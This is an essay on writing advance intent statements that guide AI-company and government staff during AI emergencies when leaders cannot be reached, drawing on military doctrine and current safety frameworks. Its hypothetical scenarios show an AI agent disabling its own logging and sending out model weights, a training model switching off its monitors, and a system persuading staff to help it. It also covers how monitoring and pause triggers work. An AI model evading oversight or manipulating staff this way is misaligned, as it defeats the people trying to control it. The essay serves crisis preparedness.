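# Drafting Intent Statements for Frontier AI Developers and Governments Before a Crisis

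## What a statement of intent says and when it is used

An intent statement is a short text in which leaders state, before a crisis, what they want their staff to achieve and which outcomes they will not accept. It is for staff who may have to act when they cannot reach any of their superiors. Armies write these statements for their operations and call them the commander's intent. A government ministry or a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) could write one for an emergency involving AI.

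Suppose an engineer is on call at a frontier AI company at two in the morning. An alert shows that an internal AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) has switched off part of its own logging, and that a very large file is leaving the company's network for an address nobody recognises. The file may hold a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. A thief might be using the agent's account, the agent might be acting without instructions, or a colleague might have forgotten to announce a backup. The engineer rings the head of security, then the chief technology officer, then the chief executive, and gets voicemail each time. Cutting the network link would stop the transfer, but it would also cut off service to every customer, including some hospitals.

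A procedure would help only if somebody had foreseen this exact case. Otherwise the engineer has to guess what the leaders would want: whether they would give up a night's service to protect the weights, whether they would do so on suspicion alone, and what they would hope to find when they woke up. An intent statement is an attempt to answer those questions in advance.

### Which events count, and why nobody answers

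The events that call for such a text are rare and severe. One is loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Another is a large attack that someone carries out with the help of AI, say against a power grid or a banking network; here the developer may be able to cut off the attackers' access to its model while a ministry deals with the damage. Theft of a model belongs with them because nobody can recall a copied set of weights, so the right decision an hour late may be worth nothing. An ordinary outage or an embarrassing chatbot reply can wait for the morning meeting, and so falls outside the term AI crisis. (In the first minutes staff may not know which of these they have in front of them. The engineer above does not.)

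Staff are out of contact when they must act before they can reach anyone with authority over them, or before that person can answer. This can happen simply because events move too fast, as when software finishes copying a file before anyone can convene a conference call. Communications can also fail, either because an attack has taken down the phones and the chat system or because staff suspect that an intruder, or the AI system itself, is reading and forging messages. Leaders may be ill or on a plane. They may also answer but disagree, and an official who receives opposite instructions from two ministers with overlapping powers has about as little guidance as an engineer who can reach only voicemail.

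### The Army's definition

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its manual on how commanders direct their forces, gives the fullest short account of what a statement of intent should contain. It defines commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the desired military end state. The intent should help subordinates get the results the commander wants "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The July 2019 edition appears to be current, since it is the one listed in the USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from the headquarters of US Army Europe and Africa.

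That last clause is the most important part. While events follow the plan, subordinates can follow it too, and they hardly need to know what the commander was thinking. They need the intent once events depart from the plan. The intent also sets the limits within which a subordinate may improvise during an operation.

The Army leaves the format to the commander, but names three things the statement may contain: purpose, key tasks and end state.

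*Purpose* is the reason for acting, and the Army wants a broader reason than the one in the mission statement. A mission statement already gives a reason for its task, such as taking a bridge so that the division can cross a river. The purpose in the intent explains why the division wants to cross, for example to cut off an enemy retreat. If the bridge has been destroyed, a subordinate can work out from the mission statement alone that a ford would do. But if the enemy has already left by another road, the subordinate needs to know the broader purpose to see that there is no point in crossing.

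A statement of purpose can be too broad to guide a decision. In a comment on Leakey's *Disciplined Initiative and The Commander's Intent* (2015), an article by an instructor at the US Army's staff college, one reader imagined a broad purpose for the 1944 Normandy landings, which was to defeat the Nazi regime, restore borders and deter aggression. The reader called it true but "a throw away line". The complaint is fair, because a purpose guides a choice only if it counts against at least one of the options. "To develop AI for the benefit of humanity" would help the engineer no more than the voicemail did.

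*Key tasks* are the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state. The commander does not assign them to any one unit. Subordinates rely on them when the plan no longer fits, so the Army wants each key task to come with its own purpose. For a civilian text, "key priorities" is the better name, and ranking them is useful. According to Leakey, key tasks had too often grown into a "laundry list" of everything the commander thought necessary, until staffs could no longer tell which items were key. Doctrine writers cut them from the intent in 2010 but restored them in 2012 because subordinate commanders had too little to plan with. Leakey's examples each join an action to a reason, such as restoring essential services to an acceptable level so that life can return to normal. An AI developer's equivalent might be to keep the weights inside the company's network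 because nobody can recall a copy.

*End state* is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. Army commanders may describe it by relating the condition of their own force to that of the enemy, the terrain and the civilian surroundings. In one brigade commander's version, written for a training exercise and reprinted in Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, the leading enemy battalion was destroyed, the brigade held two named passes, and its troops were ready to defend against the regiments coming behind. Anyone on the ground could check these conditions. According to Leakey, some people in the doctrine community would reduce the intent to the end state, because the purpose and the essential tasks already appear elsewhere in the orders. In Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), a collection of military research on the subject, the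 Canadian colonel Bernd Horn describes the intent as a statement of the desired end state and of acceptable risk. The Army's three parts don't include acceptable risk. That is a large omission for the engineer, who at two in the morning doesn't know how much harm from a false alarm the leaders would accept.

The Army's guidance is that a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Soldiers two echelons, or levels of command, below the author should easily remember and clearly understand it, even without the order in front of them. In a large company, the person two levels below the chief executive may still be a director, and the engineer on the night shift may be three levels further down, so a developer that copied the two-echelon rule literally would be writing for the wrong people.

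### Acting on it

The US Army treats acting on the commander's intent as a duty and calls it disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. They then act to achieve what the commander wanted and report when they can. If there is time, they first try to tell the commander what has changed and what they propose. If they cannot make contact, or would lose a brief opportunity by waiting, they must depart from their orders. Before acting, they consider whether the action would further the higher commander's intent and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation. If they are unsure whether to call or act, the Army tells them to act, provided they can stay within the intent.

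The Army's example is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. The 3,400 American paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea, but winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communication lines, blocked roads and attacked whatever enemy positions they found instead of spending hours regrouping. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The Army chose this example because it came out well, which it did partly because confusion among the defenders was itself useful.

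Shattuck also describes a less successful case, Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, in which General Moshe Dayan gave brigade commanders a target, a deadline and almost complete independence. At one point an entire brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that the capacity for misadventure had been "limitless". People who each act sensibly on the same purpose can still get in one another's way. In a data centre, for example, one team could cut the network just as another is using it to send a shutdown command.

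### Klein's seven parts

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people decide under pressure, came at the content from the reader's side. If you could interrogate the person giving the orders, Klein asked, what would you ask? The answer has seven parts, which Batista (2008), in *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)*, takes from Klein's book *Sources of Power*:

1. Purpose: the higher-level goals that the task serves.
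2. Objective: a picture of the result the leader is after.
3. Sequence: which steps come first and which follow.
4. Rationale: why the leader chose this plan over another.
5. Key decisions: choices that staff may face along the way.
6. Anti-goals: results that nobody wants.
7. Constraints, along with anything else staff should weigh.

The first two parts are close to the Army's purpose and end state. The last two, anti-goals and constraints, are easy to confuse. An anti-goal is a result to avoid, such as a hospital losing a service it depends on. A constraint restricts the action itself, such as a ban on deleting logs, and holds even when breaking it would serve the purpose. Both belong under limits in an intent statement, and the Army's three named parts have no separate place for either.

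Klein built this list from 35 intent statements that commanders had written during brigade and battalion field exercises at the US National Training Center, as Stewart (2009) recounts in *Mission Command*. Klein's group worked through the statements with seven US Army officers, each with more than twenty years' service. After settling on the seven parts, Klein split the statements into blocks that each expressed one idea and assigned every block to a part. Thirty-four of the 35 statements described the desired outcome. Only eight gave the higher-level purpose, and commanders used anti-goals least of all. More than a third of all the content concerned the plan, which the order already set out elsewhere.

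Eight out of 35 is striking for an army that expects its officers to understand the plan two levels up. Klein suspected the setting was responsible, because nobody was playing the division or the corps in these exercises and so there was little higher purpose to report. Stewart suggests instead that the omission reflects a habit of close control, since soldiers with little freedom in how they reach an objective do not need to know what it is for. Neither explanation can be ruled out from 35 statements written at one training centre.

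(The figures also vary a little in the retelling. *Short Bursts*, a later Canadian article, puts purpose in 19% of the 35 samples, whereas eight of 35 is 23%, and no whole number of statements out of 35 comes to 19%. It also gives the range of lengths, 21 to 484 words, for the 35 statements, while Shattuck gives the same range for a larger collection of 97. Perhaps the 19% belongs to the larger collection as well. Purpose is in a small minority on any of these counts.)

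Commanders do not always follow the rule about brevity. Most of the 97 statements averaged between 76 and 200 words, and many were too long for a brief paragraph. Shattuck reprints a long one by the brigade commander whose end state appears above. It opens with a purpose, protecting the rear of the corps while more forces arrive, but most of it tells each unit where to go and what to do there. The commander took pride in writing clear statements. Later in the exercise, a battalion commander asked him what his unit was really for. Somewhat frustrated, the brigade commander told him to take care of one thing, because if he got it wrong another task force would not get through. Shattuck thinks this outburst was arguably the better intent statement. It gives a priority and a reason, and leaves the method to the person carrying it out.

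Trainers writing for the Center for Army Lessons Learned saw intent statements grow longer in much smaller units too, where commanders tried to mirror the statements of the two headquarters above them and ended up with long briefings. The trainers advised commanders to reread those statements and then find the single most important thing their own unit had to do.

### What officers say they want

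Stewart compares Klein's count with two surveys that asked officers what an intent statement should contain. P. J. Murphy had 76 Australian officers, from captain to colonel, rate Klein's seven parts on a six-point scale from "very low" to "critical", with "mission objectives" split off as an eighth part at the request of Australian experts. J. J. Molloy and colleagues asked 103 British personnel, 98 of them from the army, to name the kinds of information without a list and then indicate how important each was. Stewart matched the British categories to Klein's as closely as the wording allowed.

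| Part of the statement | Klein: 35 US statements, by how many include it | Murphy: 76 Australian officers, by rating | Molloy: 103 British personnel, by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objectives | 1 (shared) | 1 | 2 |
| Image of the desired outcome | 1 (shared) | 2 | 1 |
| Sequence of the plan | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Rationale for the plan | 4 | 7 | no equivalent |
| Constraints | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Key decisions | 6 | 5 | no equivalent |
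| Higher-level purpose | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Anti-goals | 8 | 8 | no equivalent |

All three groups put objectives and outcome at the top, but purpose ranked third for the Australians, fourth for the British and seventh in the American orders.

Murphy and Molloy surveyed the opinions of Australian and British officers, while Klein examined orders that American commanders had written in exercises. The studies therefore do not show that officers value purpose but forget to write it down. Stewart makes this point too, and adds that Klein never claimed that the most frequent parts were the most important. Stewart made that assumption in order to compare the three columns.

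Stewart leans towards the view that the two armies differ, with Americans using intent to lead subordinates to a particular solution and the British using it to define the limits of the problem. Another survey, by A. D. Firth, gives this some support. It asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task, its purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80% of the British chose the intent and none chose the task, while 40% of the Americans chose the intent and the rest split about evenly between the task and its purpose. But the British in Molloy's survey ranked the plan of action above the purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a clear difference between the two armies.

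The finding about anti-goals is better supported because it appears both in what officers wrote and in what they said. American commanders used them least, Australian officers rated them lowest, and British respondents, who could name anything they liked, produced no such category. One reason may be that soldiers already know much of what their commander would reject. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann distinguish explicit intent, which a commander states, from implicit intent, the much larger part that everyone takes as understood. In a chapter of Stouffer and Farley, Stewart suggests that because commanders write about what they want, a subordinate's ability to recognise what they would reject may depend on implicit intent. If so, commanders can reasonably leave anti-goals out as long as their subordinates share that implicit understanding.

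### What changes for a company or a ministry

A military commander writes the intent for a particular operation, with a map, a plan and a date. An AI developer or a ministry has to write it months or years before an event whose nature it does not know. It cannot include most of what filled Klein's 35 statements, because it has no sequence of steps to describe, no rationale for choosing them, and little to say about the decisions that will come up. It can still state purpose, outcome, anti-goals and constraints, so it must depend heavily on the two parts that American commanders wrote least often. A military intent is also surrounded by a larger order, and *Short Bursts* notes that everything in Klein's list beyond purpose and objective can go elsewhere in that order. A company may have incident plans, but it has no operation order in which to put this other material.

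There may also be no enemy. A theft or an attack involves an adversary, but in a loss of control the danger is the company's own product, and in a false alarm there is no danger. The Army's preference for action presupposes an opponent who benefits from delay. Its 1941 field manual warned that inaction would bring "more severe censure" than an error of judgment. An engineer who shuts down a healthy system cuts off the hospitals that use it without stopping any opponent, but the harm from waiting while the model's weights leave the company is irreversible. Leaders have to write down which error they fear more, because staff cannot infer it from military doctrine.

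The readers are also civilians. According to the Marine Corps University's *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent*, the length and detail of an intent should depend mainly on how well and how long the commander has known the subordinates and staff, and on how much operational experience they have between them. By that measure, a text for a new engineer who has never met the chief executive should be longer than one for a soldier, which conflicts with the rule that an intent should be a brief paragraph. Horn also warns that commanding by intent may not suit inexperienced people, or immediate crises that demand quick and decisive action. The warning about inexperience fully applies here, but the one about crises applies less to staff who are out of contact, because they have nobody to give them a direct order and would otherwise have to guess.

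*Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 monograph by US Army Major Ryan, lists three conditions that a commander must create before subordinates can use their initiative. Subordinates must be willing and able to act, have the authority to decide, and have information that points them in a useful direction. An intent statement supplies the information and can also grant the authority. Willingness is harder to create in writing. Army commanders build it over years of training, partly by standing behind subordinates who make mistakes in good faith. An engineer who expects to be fired for a mistaken shutdown will probably keep phoning superiors instead of acting.

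## How an intent statement differs from safety frameworks, incident plans and automatic stops

A leading American AI developer typically has a mission statement, a safety framework (its published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards each requires) and an incident response plan. It may also have software that halts an activity automatically. If these already settled what the engineer on call should do about the unexplained file transfer, an intent statement would be unnecessary.

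### Mission statements and safety frameworks

A company's mission statement gives its reason for existing, so it is much broader than an Army mission statement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* opens with the company's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies, lists Anthropic's legal purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A board could use a sentence like that to turn down a line of business. But the engineer could use it to defend cutting the link, because whoever holds stolen weights might hurt people, or leaving it up, because there are patients in those hospitals.

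The rest of OpenAI's framework is far more specific. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, largely to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which contains its own rules for the most serious risks. In the newer framework, severe harm includes a single incident that a model materially contributed to and that caused more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework also sorts models into tiers by what they can do, including three tiers for loss of control. A model in the second tier works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these three tiers exploratory.

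Tiers of this kind help a company decide whether to train, use or release a model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for an unreleased model, Astra, required OpenAI to pause development. But placing a model in a tier takes evaluations, outside experts and much discussion, none of which are available to the engineer at two in the morning.

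The framework would still help the engineer. OpenAI lists model weights among its critical assets, encrypts them, requires more than one person to approve access, and by default restricts what running models can send out. A very large file on its way to an unknown address is therefore a serious anomaly, and less likely to be the forgotten backup. But OpenAI does not say in the framework whether protecting the weights matters more than a night's service to customers, and the engineer has to choose between them.

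It is also not always clear who may order a halt. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes lack "clear decision authority". It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a deployment independently of the executives. It also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises on whether a model is safe to deploy. The Institute is worried about executives overruling a halt, whereas the engineer's problem is that the executives are asleep. Giving someone below them clear authority would help with both.

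One framework, xAI's, does contain something like an order. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute quotes, xAI promises to shut down the affected system completely until the company has worked out a narrower remedy. An engineer at xAI could act on that promise if they also knew who was allowed to invoke it. The Institute's reviewers were unimpressed with the policy as a whole because they found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to deployment decisions.

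### Incident response plans

An incident response plan is a procedure for detecting, grading, escalating and reporting an incident, so it is much more relevant to the engineer's night. OpenAI describes its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in about a page of the framework. The company may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer, a regulator or the press. Staff then follow set procedures to decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to notify. Response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. Afterwards the company works on the root causes, may hold a retrospective, and checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

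The engineer might not know which plan to open. OpenAI keeps a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. A transfer could be a theft, an agent disobeying instructions or a colleague's backup, so it might fall under either plan or neither.

OpenAI's public description also does not cover who decides when the leaders are absent. The framework's chapter on responsibility assigns it to companies, not to a person the engineer could call. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited, under its board of directors, is responsible for compliance in the EU. The internal plan probably names someone, and may well give a duty officer real powers, but an outsider cannot check.

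OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an account of new safeguards from August, comes closest to a night-time instruction. If the company's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

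This is a default action for staff to take when they cannot tell which action is right. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on, and staff can follow it without first reaching the chief executive. In effect, OpenAI's leaders have put in writing that they fear wrongly continuing more than wrongly stopping, at least for this kind of activity.

However, OpenAI requires the monitoring only for all tool use by Astra and for training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. Suppose the engineer's agent runs on Astra. The engineer may pause the agent, but if a thief is using the agent's account, the file may keep moving. The engineer then faces the same decision about the network link and the hospitals, which the rule does not mention. The rule is also much too slow for a file transfer, though the delay is probably tolerable for a training run. OpenAI aims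 to send the alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing the activity, so with the 30 minutes for checking, nearly an hour could pass before anyone has to pause anything.

#### What companies report about their emergency plans

In a survey for its index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five elements of an emergency response they had in place:

- the ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, with a successful test in the past year
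- the ability to restrict particular capabilities quickly, also with a test in the past year
- at least one full live drill in the past 12 months
- a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at the relevant government agencies

The Institute grades broad domains and does not score this question. Its closest grade is for existential safety, which covers internal monitoring as well as a company's long-term strategy and research.

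| Company | Answer on emergency response | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refers to its published policies | D+ |
| OpenAI | Describes its arrangements in its own words | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | No answer shown | D |
| Meta | No answer shown | F |
| Z.ai | Claims all five | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Did not return the survey | F |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is the only company that claims to have a named commander, a roster and a yearly drill. It made the same claims for the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. It still gets an F, presumably because it has published no strategy for existential risk and, by the Institute's count, no technical safety research. The Institute also cannot verify that the commander, roster and drill exist.

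OpenAI wrote that it has escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, and that it can roll back a model worldwide, as it did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Its answer does not mention a drill or a single named commander. Anthropic pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework), its Frontier Compliance Framework and its transparency pages. In the Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises to log all critical AI development and to have AI search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. Google DeepMind's framework provides for extra safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, where the risk from internal use would otherwise be unacceptable. These commitments make it more likely that someone will be alerted to a problem, but they don't settle what that person is allowed to do about it.

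Even a plan with all five elements would not be an intent statement. A plan is a series of steps, and whoever writes it has to imagine the incident well enough to put them in order. The US Army's 1905 field regulations made this distinction. They call for a letter of guidance when the person giving an order cannot fully forecast the circumstances, and the letter should "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means". An engineer can use an incident plan to look up whom to page and how to grade the event. A letter of guidance is for deciding what to do next if the event is graded "severe" and nobody answers the page.

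### Automatic stops

An automatic stop, such as a household fuse box, halts an activity when a measurement crosses a set value, without waiting for a person. A "kill switch", as politicians use the term, usually isn't automatic, because someone has to decide to use it.

OpenAI's monitoring is a hybrid of the two. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, but people make the final decision to pause. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors.

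If an automatic stop had triggered that night, the transfer would have ended before the engineer's phone rang. The engineer would still have had to decide whether to restart the service for the hospitals and whether to shut down anything else the agent had touched. If the stop had not triggered, the engineer would have known only that no measurement had crossed its limit, which is little reassurance because the agent had just switched off part of its own logging.

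### What governments have written

Governments have generally made less progress. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that developers' frameworks did not agree on how to escalate, and that governments and developers had no shared view of which warning signs mattered. The report advised developers to write well-defined escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which came a year later, is one such protocol, but it applies only to part of one company's work.

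*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already noted that the US government's National Preparedness Report left out AI, and had asked for triggers, drills and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. In one of its scenarios, employees at an AI company see that a new system threatens national security, but they never become useful whistleblowers because they do not know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously.

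China has the most developed written plans for AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. A Chinese company's night staff could therefore look up how serious an incident is and which phase of the response they are in. But Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They propose requiring safety frameworks like the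 American ones. They compare these frameworks to fire-resistant building codes, and say they are more interested in codes than in fire escapes, which an intent statement more closely resembles.

Australia decided in December 2025 to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis arrangements. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) objects that the closest existing category, the cyber incident, covers events that damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. That excludes a model that coaches someone through making a biological weapon, or one that copies itself out of its operator's reach. The cyber plan would put the wrong minister in charge and bring in the wrong experts. The article calls for a separate plan that makes clear, among other things, "who can authorise what".

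Recent proposals in the United States concern powers more than plans. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits but did not require one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains. The experts' November recommendations included a kill switch for dangerous releases, according to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Members of Congress made their own proposals that same week. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, counted three proposals in all on 23 November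 2026, none of them law.

The commentary's complaint is that a legislature can authorise a shutdown in one sentence without settling what evidence should trigger it, who may act, or whether anybody has ever tested the procedure. Even a well-drafted power would leave a duty officer in a ministry in much the same position as the engineer, holding a switch and wondering whether the minister would want it thrown. (A switch for releases would not help the engineer at all, since the company never released the agent.)

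Existing law mostly concerns what happens after an incident. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's new law allows 72 hours, and California's allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The earliest of these deadlines would fall most of a day after the file was gone.

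### The argument for written intent

The argument for adding an intent statement to all this has four premises:

1. In some emergencies, staff must act before they can reach their leaders.
2. No set of rules written in advance covers every such case.
3. Staff can judge the remaining cases well enough.
4. They judge better when they know what their leaders want and why.

None of the four claims is obvious, but if all are true, leaders who write nothing down will get worse decisions than they could have had.

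#### Leaders may be out of reach

One good objection to intent statements is that a duty roster seems to fully solve the problem of a chief executive who can't be reached. If a named commander is awake at every hour, nobody has to guess what the chief executive would want. A company without a roster should probably set one up before it drafts a statement of any kind.

But the commander on duty is rarely the chief executive. A response lead can presumably roll back a model, but may not feel entitled to cut off hospitals. If that decision belongs to someone senior who is asleep, the commander has the same problem the engineer had. Rosters also rely on phones and chat systems that an intruder may be reading. And the US Army's case for delegation applies even when communications work, because no single person ever knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with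 the number of them. So a roster makes it less common for staff to have no leader they can reach, but the commander on duty still needs the intent statement and is its most important reader.

#### Rules run out, but a fixed trigger might not

Helmuth von Moltke, the nineteenth-century chief of the Prussian general staff, believed that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. The mismatch the Australian commentators describe is a modern version of this problem, in which officials have a plan, but for a different kind of event.

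Defenders of fixed triggers can accept all of this. The people writing a rule do not have to foresee every case if it has a good enough catch-all, and "pause unless you can show that the alarm is false" applies even to alarms that nobody imagined. A fixed rule also takes the decision away from staff who may be tired, afraid of their managers, or persuaded by the AI system itself. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the system wins the trust of many employees with useful scientific ideas and becomes good at persuading people to help it. If staff are free to interpret a purpose, it could also persuade them about what that purpose requires. It cannot persuade a circuit that cuts the connection, and the circuit acts faster than any engineer. Chatham House, the London policy institute, has made a similar argument at the international level. It wants red lines that activate ready-made protocols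 when crossed, because complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis.

A fixed trigger or an automatic stop works better than relying on someone to interpret an intent statement in the many cases where the harm is irreversible and stopping causes little disruption, as with most training runs.

The case for an automatic stop is less convincing where the stop itself hurts people. Pausing all of a company's outgoing network traffic would cut off hospitals that rely on it each time a detector misfired, and staff would soon distrust or disable the detector. Triggers also involve more judgment than they seem to. OpenAI bases its finding that a model has crossed a threshold on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which is sensible but not automatic.

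Developers can also change fixed triggers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached red lines. Intent statements have the same weakness, since the same leaders could rewrite them just as easily. The two can be used together. The trigger handles the first minutes of the cases it can measure, and the statement applies when the trigger has not fired, or has fired and somebody must decide what comes next.

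#### Whether staff can judge well enough

The most damaging objection comes from the military doctrine itself. The US Army tells commanders to allow subordinates as much freedom as the acceptable level of risk permits. It lists legal and ethical ambiguity, training, trust and shared understanding among the factors that should decide how tightly commanders hold control, and it calls for tighter control when several units must coordinate closely. In an AI emergency, almost all of these factors seem to favor tight control, because the stakes may be enormous, the law is unsettled, few staff have trained for anything like it, and two teams can easily undo each other's work. By the Army's criteria, leaders should keep these decisions for themselves.

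The history also suggests that a developer cannot establish this style of command just by sending its night-shift staff a written paragraph. The Prussians worked towards it for most of a century after Napoleon defeated them at Jena, through decades of debate, the growth of a professional officer corps and three wars, before they codified it in 1888.

Part of the reply is that tight control requires someone who is available to give orders. When nobody answers the phone, the engineer will still decide something, even if only to keep calling, and the only question is how much guidance the engineer has. The Army accepts this and expects subordinates to use their initiative once their orders no longer make sense, even in a tightly controlled operation.

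Leaders can also exercise control in writing. The Army has commanders identify the decisions that only they may make. A developer could let night staff pause, isolate and preserve a model, but reserve for executives any decision to delete or restart it. The staff would then have far less freedom than the paratroopers had in Sicily, and the doctrine's warning is a good reason to keep it that limited.

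Writing intent down also spares subordinates some ethical decisions. The Army wants the higher commander to identify and reduce risk, including ethical risk, as far as possible, so that subordinates do not face risk decisions unnecessarily. Whether to interrupt hospital service to prevent the theft of a model is an ethical decision of this kind, and leaders who stay silent leave it to junior staff on duty. The Army also holds that a commander can delegate authority but never responsibility, so the leaders would remain answerable for the result either way.

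#### Whether a stated purpose helps

The US Army teaches as doctrine that subordinates who understand the intent are far more likely to use their initiative effectively when something unexpected happens. One example it gives is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the opposing army and push as far as possible into enemy country, damaging the enemy's war resources on the way, and left the plan of campaign to him. The letter is a good example of stated intent, but the Army presents it as a case of command through shared understanding and trust. Because Grant and Sherman already understood each other so well, it is hard to know how much the letter added.

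A sceptic could go further and argue that a stated purpose makes judgment worse, because it gives people a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do, when they might otherwise have hesitated. Told to protect the public, one engineer might cut the link to keep a thief from getting the weights, while another might leave it up for the patients' sake, and both could quote the statement afterwards.

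This criticism is fair when a purpose stands alone, but much weaker once the leaders add a priority rule, a sentence that says which aim comes first when two conflict. Suppose the engineer had read that the company would rather lose a night of service than its weights, would accept several false alarms to avoid one theft, and wanted staff to warn the hospitals as they cut the link. Two engineers with that text would find it hard to reach opposite conclusions. Grant's letter shows that a purpose can be enough for a trusted general, but it is poor evidence about an engineer who has never met the chief executive, so the claim needs to be tested directly on such engineers, with and without the text.

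## Stating the purpose when safety and commercial aims conflict

A priority rule is fairly easy to write for the unexplained file transfer, since few leaders would risk losing their model's weights to keep a service running for one night. The rule is harder to write when stopping would sacrifice something the leaders count as part of their purpose. Suppose a developer's strongest model, still in training, starts switching off the systems that monitor it. The researcher on duty can halt the run but cannot reach anyone senior, and a rival that everyone at the company considers careless is a few weeks behind.

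OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit all of humanity, guides this researcher no better than it guided the engineer. Halting would protect humanity from this model, but continuing would keep the careless rival from getting there first. The researcher could quote OpenAI's 2018 Charter in good faith to support either choice. In it, OpenAI worries about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and a few lines later says that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective.

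People with the same goal can disagree about whether a careful company should pause. As a made-up example, suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% if the careful company builds AGI first and 15% if a careless rival does, and the rival has a 20% chance of being first. The total risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%. If the careful company pauses for six months to fix its monitoring, the risk from its own AGI drops to 3%, but the rival's chance of being first rises to 50%, and the total risk rises to 9%. If the fix takes only one night, the rival's chance might rise only to 21%, and the total risk would fall to about 5.5%.

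So the case for racing depends on how much of the lead a halt would use up. Whether to stop for half a year is a real strategic question, and the leaders will be awake for it. A halt until morning costs almost none of the lead. Leaders who disagree about the long pause can therefore still agree to tell night staff that safety comes before the lead until someone senior answers. (Many short halts could add up to a long one, but the leaders can count them in the morning and change the rule.)

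### Revenue, the lead and national advantage

"Safety versus competition" covers several different conflicts, and a sentence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

The clearest conflict is between safety and revenue. Halting a model loses sales and upsets customers. But hardly anyone at a company with a charitable mission would defend revenue as an end in itself, so its leaders can rank revenue below safety without giving up any of their stated beliefs.

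The conflict between safety and staying ahead of rivals is harder to resolve, because a company can sincerely describe its lead as a safety measure. Ranking safety above profit doesn't address that argument.

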